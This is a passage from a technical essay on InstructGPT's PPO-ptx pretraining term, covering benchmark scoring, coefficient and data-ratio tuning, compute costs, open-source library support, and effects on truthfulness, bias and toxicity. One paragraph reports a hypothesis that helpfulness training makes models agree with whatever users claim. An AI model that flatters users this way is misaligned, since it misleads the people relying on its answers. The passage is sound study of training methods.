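One DROP question about age groups has the reference answer "25 to 44", and a model that writes exactly this gets an F1 of 1. If it writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44.", a simple word-overlap F1 is 0.4, because the three reference words make up only a quarter of the twelve words in the answer. If it opens with "Let's compare the groups." and gives the answer on the next line, the score is 0. A model that answered every question correctly in the twelve-word style would score 40 on DROP, while GPT-3's few-shot score was 35. Wording alone can therefore change a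 score by more than the whole decline that PPO caused.

SQuADv2 has a similar problem. When the background paragraph doesn't contain the answer, the model is prompted to reply with the exact phrase "Not in background." A model that replies "There is no mention of this" scores zero, even though it correctly recognized that the answer is missing.

The results across tasks fit this explanation fairly well. In the few-shot tests at 175B, PPO's large losses relative to GPT-3 came on tests where the model writes its answer: 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 13.4 on translation, 14.4 on WSC, 9.4 on QuAC and 7.5 on DROP. On tests scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, PPO lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag, lost nothing on SST and gained 9.7 on RTE. But the two groups of tests also differ in the skills they require. Labelling a film review as positive is easier than counting and comparing figures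 in a passage, and a damaged model might still manage the first.

WSC is some evidence for a real loss of ability. The model writes its answer there too, but the scoring program apparently only checks whether the answer contains the right name, so writing a full sentence should not lower the score. PPO still got 15 fewer questions right than GPT-3. The check is crude, since a long answer that mentions both people also passes, and there are only 104 questions.

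The most informative comparison may be between the 6B models on SQuADv2. Without examples, PPO and PPO-ptx both scored about 47, well below GPT-3's 58.66. Four example passages with short answers raised PPO to 52.34 and PPO-ptx to 63.78, above GPT-3's few-shot score of 62.33. The PPO-ptx model could evidently still read the passages, and its low zero-shot score came mostly from the form of its answers. PPO's score stayed low even with examples, which could mean that it had lost some reading ability or had become worse at copying a pattern from examples.

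Pretraining text would help with either problem because it contains facts as well as many lists, tables and question-and-answer pages in which each item follows the form of the last. A model that keeps training on such text practises continuing patterns, which helps it on few-shot tests. Part of what the term recovered may therefore be GPT-3's habit of continuing a prompt's pattern rather than knowledge that PPO had erased. The distinction has little practical importance for a developer whose customers put examples in their prompts, but it matters more for whether RLHF makes models forget.

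Someone could test this without training a new model, because Ouyang and colleagues released their models' answers for all the tests in which the model writes text. A grader could mark each answer right or wrong regardless of its wording. If PPO's answers were nearly as accurate as GPT-3's, most of the measured drop in performance would be due to style.

The InstructGPT team argued that these benchmarks mostly don't measure what users want, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests. A recovered SQuADv2 score is a sign that training did not damage a skill it didn't target, but it is a weak guide to how good the assistant is.

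Later work has used harder tests on which style matters less. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a modified form of SFT, measures the alignment tax on GSM8K (school mathematics problems with numerical answers) and on MMLU and GPQA (multiple-choice exam questions, at graduate level in GPQA). In its experiments on human alignment data, ordinary SFT caused a severe tax before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3's zero-shot results on DROP had already shown the same effect, and a pretraining term added only during PPO comes too late to prevent it.

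## Choosing the coefficient and the amount of pretraining data

The pretraining term has two main settings, the coefficient γ and the pretraining data ratio. Ouyang and colleagues chose γ = 27.8 and a ratio of 8. They did most of their search on the smallest model (1.3B parameters), where each run takes less compute, and then used the same values for the 6B and 175B models.

### The sweep over γ

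The team trained 1.3B models with different values of γ and compared their F1 scores on SQuADv2 and DROP and their validation reward, which is the reward model's average score on responses to prompts that the model did not train on. A good γ brings the F1 scores back up without lowering the validation reward much.

The performance drops on both benchmarks disappeared when γ was 20 or more. The validation reward fell as γ rose, but it fell only slightly at some values where the benchmarks recovered. The benchmarks were not equally sensitive to γ, so a value just large enough for one task may be too small for another. This is a reason to choose a value somewhat above the threshold, such as 27.8.

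The threshold makes sense if the pretraining term mainly prevents damage. Once its gradient is strong enough to keep the model's predictions of ordinary text from getting worse, a stronger gradient adds little benefit but still interferes with the updates that increase reward, so reward keeps falling as the coefficient rises.

People rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings hardly changed with the exact value of γ. This is compatible with a falling validation reward. Under the reward model's preference formula, a drop of 0.1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-reward response only about 52.5% of the time, and raters would need to compare a great many responses to detect that difference.

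The claim that the score drops disappeared at 1.3B probably refers to tests with worked examples, because the finished 1.3B model recovered almost nothing on either benchmark without them. A γ of 20 or more is therefore unlikely to restore the scores for a developer whose users rarely put examples in their prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues write that a coefficient of 27.8 "seems to work well across model sizes". The final few-shot scores support this, since PPO-ptx recovered a larger share of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP at 6B and 175B than at 1.3B. This shows that 27.8 was good enough at 175B, but not that it was the best value, because the sweep they describe used only the 1.3B model. The number is also less exact than it looks. They searched over learning rates and KL coefficients in evenly spaced steps on a logarithmic scale, which tends to produce odd figures like 27.8.

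### How much pretraining text each update needs

The program estimates the pretraining gradient from a random sample of passages, and the estimate is noisy because passages differ. If $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged over all the pretraining data and $n$ is the number of passages in a minibatch, the term contributes

$$\gamma\,\hat g_n = \gamma\,(\bar g + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \text{typical size of } \varepsilon_n \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

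where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error of the estimate and $s$ measures how much the gradients of single passages differ from the average. Raising γ enlarges the useful part and the error together. Only more passages reduce the error relative to the useful part, so a developer can't make up for too little text by using a larger coefficient.

Ouyang and colleagues tried ratios of 4, 8 and 32 with γ held constant, but don't give the model size for these runs. At a ratio of 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. At 8, training took twice as long as without the term. At 32, some preliminary runs got better human ratings, but training took several times as long. They chose 8 as a compromise.

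The table supplements these results with calculations that assume minibatches of 64 episodes, a run of 256,000 episodes, and training time proportional to the number of passages.

| Data ratio | Passages per minibatch | Passages per run | Error, relative to a ratio of 8 | Training time, relative to PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1.0 million | 1.4 | about 1.5 |
| 8 | 512 | 2.0 million | 1 | 2 (reported) |
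| 32 | 2,048 | 8.2 million | 0.5 | about 5 |

Going from 8 to 32 only halves the error, for about two and a half times the training time.

The loss on pretraining text can rise even while the model is training on that text. The starting model already predicts such text well, so $\bar g$ is small at first and the error can easily be larger. Random changes to a model that is already good at something mostly make it worse. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, including the noise, so when the gradient is noisier, the consistent part of the signal gets a smaller share of each step. This weakens the pretraining term even though γ is the same.

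Human raters hardly noticed changes in γ, but they seem to have preferred the model trained with more passages, at a ratio of 32. One possible reason is that noise from the pretraining gradient also disturbs what the model learns from the reward, so reducing that noise with more passages helps both objectives. However, the runs were preliminary, and the ratings are reported without numbers.

### Longer runs and higher learning rates

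The pretraining term does not prevent performance loss indefinitely. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the standard PPO-ptx training at 1.3B for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, with three random seeds. Each prompt appeared about 16 times per run. The model initially scored above GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP but ended slightly below it. They found no benefit from training the 1.3B model beyond 256,000 episodes, though they left open whether more prompts or a larger model would change that.

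At the start of that run, before reinforcement learning, the model did better than GPT-3 on both benchmarks. The SFT baseline of the same size, trained for much longer on the demonstrations, scored 12 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with worked examples and 15 points below without them. So at 1.3B, the short supervised stage doesn't seem to have lowered scores on these two tests, and the drop came later, during reinforcement learning. The comparison with the SFT baseline can't separate the effect of the shorter training from that of the 10% pretraining text in the starting model's data.

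The pretraining term also affected training stability. For the 1.3B and 6B models, the team tried learning rates from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$, both with and without the term. Without it, every run with a learning rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. That limit is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The two learning rates they tried at 175B, $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.74 \times 10^{-6}$, look like the first two steps of a seven-value logarithmic grid. If so, three of the seven were too high for PPO alone.

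PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate, judging by human ratings. Adam may again explain this. With Adam, the learning rate largely fixes the size of each step, and the reward's gradient controls only part of that step because it is added to the pretraining gradient. The pretraining gradient also opposes updates that damage the model's general use of language, which is often how a run starts to fail.

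The team picked the checkpoints with the highest human ratings as the final models, so the PPO and PPO-ptx models of a given size may have used different learning rates. A higher learning rate generally takes a model further from its starting point, so some of the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx on the benchmarks could come from the learning rate rather than the pretraining text.

The team still had to tune the KL penalty coefficient β when using the pretraining term.

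### What the training cost

A single training run of the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much compute as one supervised fine-tuning run but only 1.6% as much as the GPT-3 pretraining run. Ouyang and colleagues report that the total cost, including experimental runs and human data collection, was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" doesn't report how much of the 60 petaflop/s-days used to train the 175B PPO-ptx model went to pretraining text. If computation was split the same way as training time, the pretraining text took half, or 30 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations gives a higher estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 2,048,000 passages of 2,000 tokens, the longest the model could read, would take about 50 petaflop/s-days at 175B. The two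 estimates are compatible if many passages were shorter, or if generating responses one token at a time used the hardware less efficiently than reading passages did.

A ratio of 32 would quadruple this part of the compute and bring the total to somewhere between 150 and 210 petaflop/s-days, or 4% to 6% of the compute used for pretraining. A company that has just pretrained a model of this size could use that much for one final run, but it would be much harder to do so for every experiment, and RLHF takes many experiments. Someone who fine-tunes a model that another company pretrained would also judge the amount differently, because their own budget never included the pretraining.

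### What Alibaba found with Qwen

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba trained its first Qwen models, which had 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. (These are not the Bai and colleagues at Anthropic who studied RLHF without pretraining gradients.) The Qwen team used PPO with a pretraining gradient to reduce the alignment tax, with a policy learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$. Their KL coefficient was 0.04, twice that of InstructGPT, but they also normalized rewards with a running mean, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

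They report three things about the pretraining gradient:

- It works only if there is far more pretraining data than PPO data.
- If the coefficient is much too large, the model learns much less from the reward model, and the final model is less well aligned as a result.
- If the coefficient is much too small, it makes only a marginal difference to the alignment tax.

All three agree with the InstructGPT experiments, in which a ratio of 4 was too low, the validation reward fell as γ rose, and benchmark scores recovered only when γ reached about 20. A second company saw the same pattern with its own base models and reward model, which is somewhat reassuring.

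But the Qwen report gives no numbers to check it. The report omits the coefficient, the data ratio, any sweep of either, and any scores with and without the term. Its benchmark tables list one chat model of each size without indicating whether it was trained with PPO, so differences between the chat and base models can't be attributed to the pretraining gradient. At 14B, the chat model scored 59.3 on GSM8K with eight worked examples, against 61.3 for the base model. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the chat model scored 43.9, against 32.3 for the base model.

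Bai and colleagues write that, with their particular reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to counteract the alignment tax on benchmarks other than code and mathematics, such as common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. This implies that the pretraining gradient still helped on code and mathematics, although they don't say so directly. In InstructGPT, however, a larger KL penalty never fully restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, which both test reading comprehension. The reward model matters because one that gives high scores to odd responses pulls the language model further from its starting point, so the KL penalty has to correct more.

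### Tuning for a different model

Developers can't simply copy InstructGPT's coefficient of 27.8, because its effect depends on how their code averages the losses and on the scale of the rewards. However, the InstructGPT results suggest a reasonable order in which to look at things.

Monitoring the loss on pretraining text takes no extra computation, since the program already calculates it at every step. If the loss climbs steadily during training, the first thing to try is more passages per minibatch, because a larger γ would also amplify the noise. If it still climbs with plenty of passages, γ is probably too small. If it stays flat but the validation reward is well below that of a run without the term, γ is probably too large. A first search can space the values of γ by a factor of about three, because the human ratings depended little on the exact value.

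A model can lose a narrow skill such as translation while its loss on pretraining text barely changes, because that loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Benchmarks for the skills that matter are therefore still necessary, and some of them should not be used to choose γ. The search should also include the length of the run, because the 512,000-episode run regressed at a γ that had been sufficient for 256,000 episodes.

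### Defaults in open-source libraries

Most developers run RLHF with an open-source library, and its defaults largely determine whether they use a pretraining term. After InstructGPT, some libraries, including Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, were built to reproduce the whole recipe. *Deepspeed Chat*, a page on a personal site that copies the project's own description, lists "Mixture Training" among its features as a way to keep the model's performance on pretraining benchmarks. DeepSpeed-Chat also included another InstructGPT technique, keeping a moving average of the weights during training.

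OpenRLHF, a widely used library, has removed its PPO-ptx coefficient, "ptx_coef". According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, which documents version 0.10.2, the developers deleted the setting along with other dead code because PPO-ptx "was never wired up in the trainer". If that is right, anyone who set the coefficient in the affected releases was running ordinary PPO without knowing it. A researcher who used it to compare PPO with PPO-ptx would have found only random differences, and might have concluded that the method does nothing. The loss settings in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* now cover clipping, the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but not pretraining text. The library's supervised trainer can still compute a next-token loss over whole sequences, so users can still train on the pretraining objective before reinforcement learning.

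LightRFT, the library that contains OpenDILab's PPO trainer, still implements the term. At each training step, the trainer loads one batch of pretraining text and combines its gradient with PPO's before a single optimizer step, much as InstructGPT did. The size of the text batch determines the data ratio, so matching InstructGPT's ratio with the trainer's default minibatch of 8 episodes takes 64 passages per batch. The trainer also normalizes the advantages, which is another reason a coefficient of 27.8 would not have the same effect there.

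PaddleNLP, a language-model library built on Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework, also supports the term. Its PPO code follows Safe RLHF, a Peking University project that computes a similar loss on demonstrations. PaddleNLP lists the pretraining loss and reward normalization among common ways to stabilize PPO. InstructGPT introduced the loss for a different purpose, but using it for stability fits the finding that PPO alone diverged at learning rates above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$.

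Two other libraries do not appear to include the term in their PPO settings. Swift lists coefficients for the KL penalty and the value model's loss but none for pretraining text. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to its training settings, likewise lists coefficients for entropy and a KL loss among the settings for the model being trained.

| Library | Pretraining term in PPO | Default KL coefficient |
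|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | Option removed | 0.01 |
| LightRFT | Available, coefficient 0 by default | 0.001 |
| Swift | Not among the listed settings | 0.05 |
| verl | Not among the listed settings | 0.001, with the KL loss off by default |

LightRFT sets the coefficient to 0 by default, but its trainer processes pretraining text whenever the user supplies any, without checking the coefficient. If a user supplies the text but forgets to set the coefficient, every step includes the extra computation and the log shows a pretraining loss as if the term were active, but the text has no effect on the weights. A short run with the coefficient at 0 can still be useful, because it shows how quickly ordinary PPO worsens the model's predictions of pretraining text. This gives some idea of whether the term is worth the extra computation for that model.

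## Effects on human preference, truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The pretraining term in PPO-ptx raises the probability of GPT-3's training text, which contains myths, stereotypes and insults, so it could bring back behaviour that human feedback had reduced. Ouyang and colleagues compared PPO with PPO-ptx by having contractors judge responses to customers' prompts and by running public tests of truthfulness, bias and toxicity.

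### Human preference

Contractors compared each model's responses with those of the 175B SFT model, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won. The prompts came from customers whose data the team kept out of training. On prompts that customers wrote for InstructGPT models, adding the pretraining term did not change the scores much. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly. The slight loss of validation reward at higher values of γ therefore doesn't seem to have made the responses noticeably worse for readers.

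The contractors still preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model's responses to those of the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3B PPO-ptx model's responses to those of the 175B GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These are mostly not instructions. A customer might, for example, type the opening line of a story and expect the model to continue it. The overall results were similar, but the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than on the first set. This is a little surprising, since such prompts look more like web text, which the pretraining term trains the model to predict. The paper does not offer an explanation, but perhaps raters still prefer responses that fit what the customer wanted, and a model closer to GPT-3 produces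 these less often.

Preference scores are a poor way to detect changes in toxicity. Contractors in the final evaluations were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, but customers' prompts rarely led to harmful responses. Categories such as violent content or insults to a protected group were too rare to show significant differences between models. Made-up facts were common enough to compare. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT, which was trained with PPO-ptx, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

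### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite the reader to repeat a common myth. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A model can avoid saying anything false by replying "I have no comment", so the more useful score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues had specially trained models grade the answers. Their question-and-answer prompt puts six example questions with answers before the real one, and gave these results:

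| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain that PPO-ptx kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 | 28% |
| 6B | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 | 72% |
| 175B | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 87% |

PPO alone made the models far more truthful on this test, although its reward came from general human preferences rather than a measure of truthfulness. Adding the pretraining term removed most of that gain in the smallest model but little of it in the largest. This may be because larger models are better at treating web pages and questions differently, but the InstructGPT experiments did not test this explanation.

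The result also depends on the prompt. The team had a second prompt, an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the 175B scores for true and informative answers:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| Instruction | 0.226 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| Instruction and six examples | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

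With the instruction alone, PPO-ptx scored higher than PPO at 175B because PPO gave more answers that were true but uninformative. About 88% of PPO's answers were true, but fewer than half of those were also informative. PPO-ptx also scored higher at 6B. With both the instruction and the examples, however, PPO-ptx's gain at 175B was only about a fifth of PPO's. Across three sizes and three prompts, PPO beat PPO-ptx in seven of nine comparisons, so the pretraining term probably reduced truthfulness, though it is hard to tell by how much.

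The automatic TruthfulQA grades also overstate the gains of the PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, for pointing this out in their acknowledgements. Human graders found significant but small improvements over GPT-3, except for the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which they rated slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic grades put that model 9 points ahead. The human ratings are probably more reliable, and they suggest that the pretraining term cancelled the whole improvement for the smallest model.

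### Bias

Two tests measure bias by giving the model a pair of sentences that differ in one detail. Winogender has 120 pairs, such as one in which a mechanic has completed "the repair" and the pronoun is either "he" or "she". CrowS-Pairs has 1,508, including one that changes a hard worker's name from Carl to Jerome. The model writes nothing. The program turns the probabilities it gives the two sentences into shares $p$ and $1-p$, and the score is their entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

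$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split gives 1 bit and complete certainty gives 0, so a higher score counts as less bias. For a single pair, a score of 0.735 means a split of roughly 79% to 21%, and 0.618 means about 85% to 15%. The published scores are averages over all the pairs. The team ran the tests with no instruction (the basic prompt), with a request to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, and with a request to use "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the 175B results:

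| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | Basic | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | Respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| Winogender | Biased | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.690 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Basic | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Biased | 0.353 | 0.223 | 0.205 |

With the basic prompt, PPO lowered the entropy, and PPO-ptx restored it almost exactly to GPT-3's level. The same happened at 1.3B and 6B, where PPO-ptx's entropy stayed within 0.01 of GPT-3's on both tests. By this measure, the pretraining term undid the increase in bias from PPO but did not make the model less biased than GPT-3.

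With either instruction, PPO-ptx returned only partway to GPT-3's results on Winogender and not at all on CrowS-Pairs, where it scored below PPO. One likely reason is that the basic test measures the probability the model assigns to plain sentences, which is very close to what the pretraining term trains. An instruction in front of the sentence makes the input look like a customer's request, so the model behaves more as RLHF trained it to.

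Entropy is a crude measure of bias because it does not depend on which sentence the model prefers. A model sure that every mechanic is a woman would score as badly as one sure that every mechanic is a man. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their models became more certain after an instruction whether or not the preferred sentence was the stereotyped one. PPO's lower entropy could therefore reflect greater confidence in general, and the return to GPT-3's score could mean that the pretraining term restored GPT-3's level of confidence.

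### Toxicity

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive, that a model has to complete. Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic, and scored the completions with Perspective API, an automatic detector that gives 0 to harmless text and 1 to toxic text. At 175B, the average scores were:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
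|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, GPT-3, PPO and PPO-ptx hardly differ in toxicity. At the two smaller sizes, PPO's toxicity was about 0.015 lower than GPT-3's, and PPO-ptx returned to within 0.002 of GPT-3. The bias tests show the same pattern, although the differences here are tiny.

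The instructions in the prompt had a much larger effect on toxicity than the pretraining term. When asked to be respectful, both PPO and PPO-ptx wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. When asked to be offensive, both wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 because they were better at following instructions. Plain PPO was slightly more toxic than PPO-ptx at 175B (0.427 against 0.400), but PPO-ptx was more toxic at 6B (0.512 against 0.382). The team published one run of each model, so the difference at 6B may be due to chance.

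Contractors also rated completions of 1,729 of these openings. They found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 after the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it. They seem to have rated only GPT-3, the SFT model and PPO-ptx, so their ratings can't separate the effect of the pretraining term from that of RLHF as a whole. The SFT model was the least toxic, but raters liked its completions least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

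### Preserving what the text contains

These results suggest that the pretraining term preserves whatever the pretraining text contains, wanted or not. French grammar and myths about heart attacks both make web text easier to predict, and the term does not distinguish between them. Ouyang and colleagues similarly warn that mixing in pretraining data may make some undesirable behaviours more likely on some tasks if the data contains them. But this explanation is inferred from scores, because the team did not trace any behaviour to particular passages or vary the content of the mixed-in text. The PPO and PPO-ptx models may also have used different learning rates.

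The pretraining term in PPO-ptx seems mainly to preserve GPT-3's behaviour on inputs that resemble ordinary documents, rather than returning the model to GPT-3's behaviour in general. It also seems to affect answers to questions less as the model gets larger. When the prompt had no instruction, bias and toxicity scores returned to GPT-3's levels at all three model sizes. The 1.3B model's gain on TruthfulQA nearly disappeared, but the 175B model kept most of its gain with the question-and-answer prompt. PPO-ptx also followed instructions to be respectful or offensive about as readily as PPO did.

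Other research makes it plausible that the pretraining term pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that when further training disturbs an aligned model, the model tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned in alignment, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger. The comparison is limited, because the paper's experiments did not involve PPO-ptx and the effect grew with model size, whereas on TruthfulQA the pretraining term hurt the smallest model most.

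Whether moving back towards GPT-3 is good or bad depends on what RLHF changed. In the InstructGPT experiments, PPO raised truthfulness, so moving back was a loss. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found the opposite on four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Using Anthropic's public preference data, it measured each model before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model). Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. The models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, and toxicity hardly changed.

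Most of the damage to truthfulness and bias came in the SFT stage, as with the zero-shot losses on DROP. Li and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness makes a model more inclined to agree with whatever the user claims. If so, pulling the model back towards its pretrained state might make it more truthful. Li and colleagues include the pretraining term in their PPO formula, but they compare training stages rather than runs with and without that term, so their results can't show whether it helps.

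### Filtering the mixed-in text

If the term preserves whatever is in the text, a developer could choose the text more carefully. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the pretraining data mixed into PPO, which they think would probably improve the method. They cite a 2021 technique by Ngo and colleagues, who wrote a set of trigger phrases and removed the documents that made a language model most likely to produce them. Models trained on the remaining text generated less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language.

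This should be cheap to try with PPO-ptx. A run draws on only a tiny part of the pretraining data, and only those passages would need filtering. Yet there seems to be no published test of it during RLHF. The closest evidence comes from filtering the data for pretraining itself, where the results are mixed:

- *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic documents made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying toxicity. A light filter that kept 99.1% of one dataset, the Pile, lowered the study's overall score for toxic generation by 1.9 and its score for identification by 0.5.
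- *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed different amounts of text from the forum 4chan into a clean web dataset. More 4chan text made the pretrained models more toxic, but after the researchers had steered them away from toxicity they were less toxic than models trained on cleaner data, up to a certain proportion.

Both results suggest that a model needs some exposure to toxic text to recognize or avoid it. But they may not carry over to PPO-ptx, because GPT-3 had already seen toxic text in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data mixed into PPO would only stop the model from training on more of it. The model might keep its ability to recognize insults, or gradually lose it, as it loses other skills under ordinary PPO. A filter can also remove more than intended. Ouyang and colleagues cite work showing that efforts to reduce toxicity can make models worse at handling text from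 under-represented groups.

Filtering toxic documents out of the pretraining data would do little for truthfulness or bias. A web page claiming that coughing stops a heart attack isn't toxic, so it would pass the filter. Removing it would take an accuracy filter, which is much harder to build. A model learns to associate mechanics with men from how often "he" appears near "mechanic" across millions of harmless sentences, and the filter would leave most of those in place.

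Ouyang and colleagues also suggested adding synthetic instructions to the pretraining mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that adding chosen text during pretraining can have lasting effects. It increased the share of text that describes AI systems behaving well, then put the models through SFT and DPO. The resulting models were better aligned than models given only SFT and DPO, with little loss of general capabilities. Because the extra text was added before human feedback, the experiment doesn't show what the same text would do as part of a pretraining term during RLHF.

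## The KL penalty compared with the pretraining term

The pretraining term doubles the training time and requires access to the pretraining data. The KL penalty is already part of RLHF, and raising its coefficient β takes no extra computation. If a stronger penalty could protect the model's other skills, a developer would not need the pretraining term.

### Raising β to 100 times its default

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term, using the 1.3B model. They set the pretraining coefficient γ to 0 and tried values of the KL coefficient β up to 2.0, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The default β is 0.02. Even at 2.0, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and high values of β sharply reduced the validation reward. The pretraining term had restored the scores on both benchmarks with only a small loss of reward.

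A β of 2.0 is a very strong penalty. The 100-token response that loses 0.19 points at the default β would lose 19 points, and a lead of one point is already large on this scale.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the model that would maximize the reward minus the penalty. His result implies that this ideal model, $\pi_\star$, treats two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt as follows:

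$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Suppose it gives two responses the same probability and one scores 0.1 higher. The ideal model makes the better response about 148 times as probable as the other when β is 0.02, but only 1.05 times as probable when β is 2.0. With β at 2.0, the ideal model is nearly identical to the reference on the training prompts, so validation reward should drop a lot. The formula also covers only responses to prompts, so it doesn't specify how the model should treat a French web page.

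The choice of reference model doesn't explain the failure. The published sweep used GPT-3 as the reference, and Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with the usual reference, the model PPO starts from. The penalty did not restore GPT-3's scores even when it pulled the model towards GPT-3 itself. The team concluded that the distribution of the pretraining data is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

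Noise may also have contributed, because PPO estimates the penalty from sampled responses and a larger β amplifies the estimation error. The experiment covers only one model size and two benchmarks. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba found that the KL penalty was enough outside code and mathematics, so the InstructGPT result may not hold for every model.

In tests with more ordinary coefficients, a stronger penalty also lowered reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which proposes a variant of PPO that learns from pairs of responses, compared values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values gave a slightly better reward for a given amount of divergence but lowered the final reward by more. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a larger penalty prevented only some of the forgetting, and weight averaging worked much better.

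### An example with two weights

A constructed example shows why the two terms can behave so differently. Imagine a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Responses to customers' prompts depend mostly on $a$, and the model's predictions of ordinary documents depend only on $b$. The numbers are invented:

$$\text{reward} = (2a-a^2) + 0.2\,(2b-b^2)$$
$$\text{KL on prompts} = a^2 + 0.1\,b^2, \qquad \text{loss on documents} = b^2$$

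Without any constraint, training moves both weights to 1, where the reward is highest. Moving $b$ adds only 0.2 to the reward but raises the document loss from 0 to 1.

With a KL penalty of weight 1, training maximizes the reward minus $(a^2 + 0.1b^2)$. The slope with respect to $a$ is $2-4a$, which is zero at $a = 0.5$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $0.4-0.6b$, which is zero at $b \approx 0.67$. With a document term of weight 1 instead, $a$ is not penalized, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $0.4-2.4b$, which is zero at $b \approx 0.17$.

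| Constraint | $a$ | $b$ | Reward | KL on prompts | Loss on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| KL penalty, weight 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Document term, weight 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The KL penalty mostly restrains $a$, which earns most of the reward and has no effect on documents. It restrains $b$ only weakly, because $b$ hardly changes the responses to prompts. The penalty can reduce the document loss to 0.03, but only at a weight of 10, which leaves a reward of 0.23. The document term reaches the same loss with a reward of 1.06. In the sweep over β, the reward likewise falls sharply before the benchmarks recover.

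The pretraining term loses its advantage over the KL penalty when prompts and documents constrain the same weights. If the loss on documents were also $a^2 + 0.1b^2$, the two terms would be the same function, and both would give a reward of 0.93 and a document loss of 0.29. In practice, the advantage should shrink as the training prompts become more varied. A prompt set with many translation, coding and reading comprehension tasks would make the KL penalty sensitive to those skills. InstructGPT's prompts left many of GPT-3's abilities uncovered.

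### Evidence from later experiments

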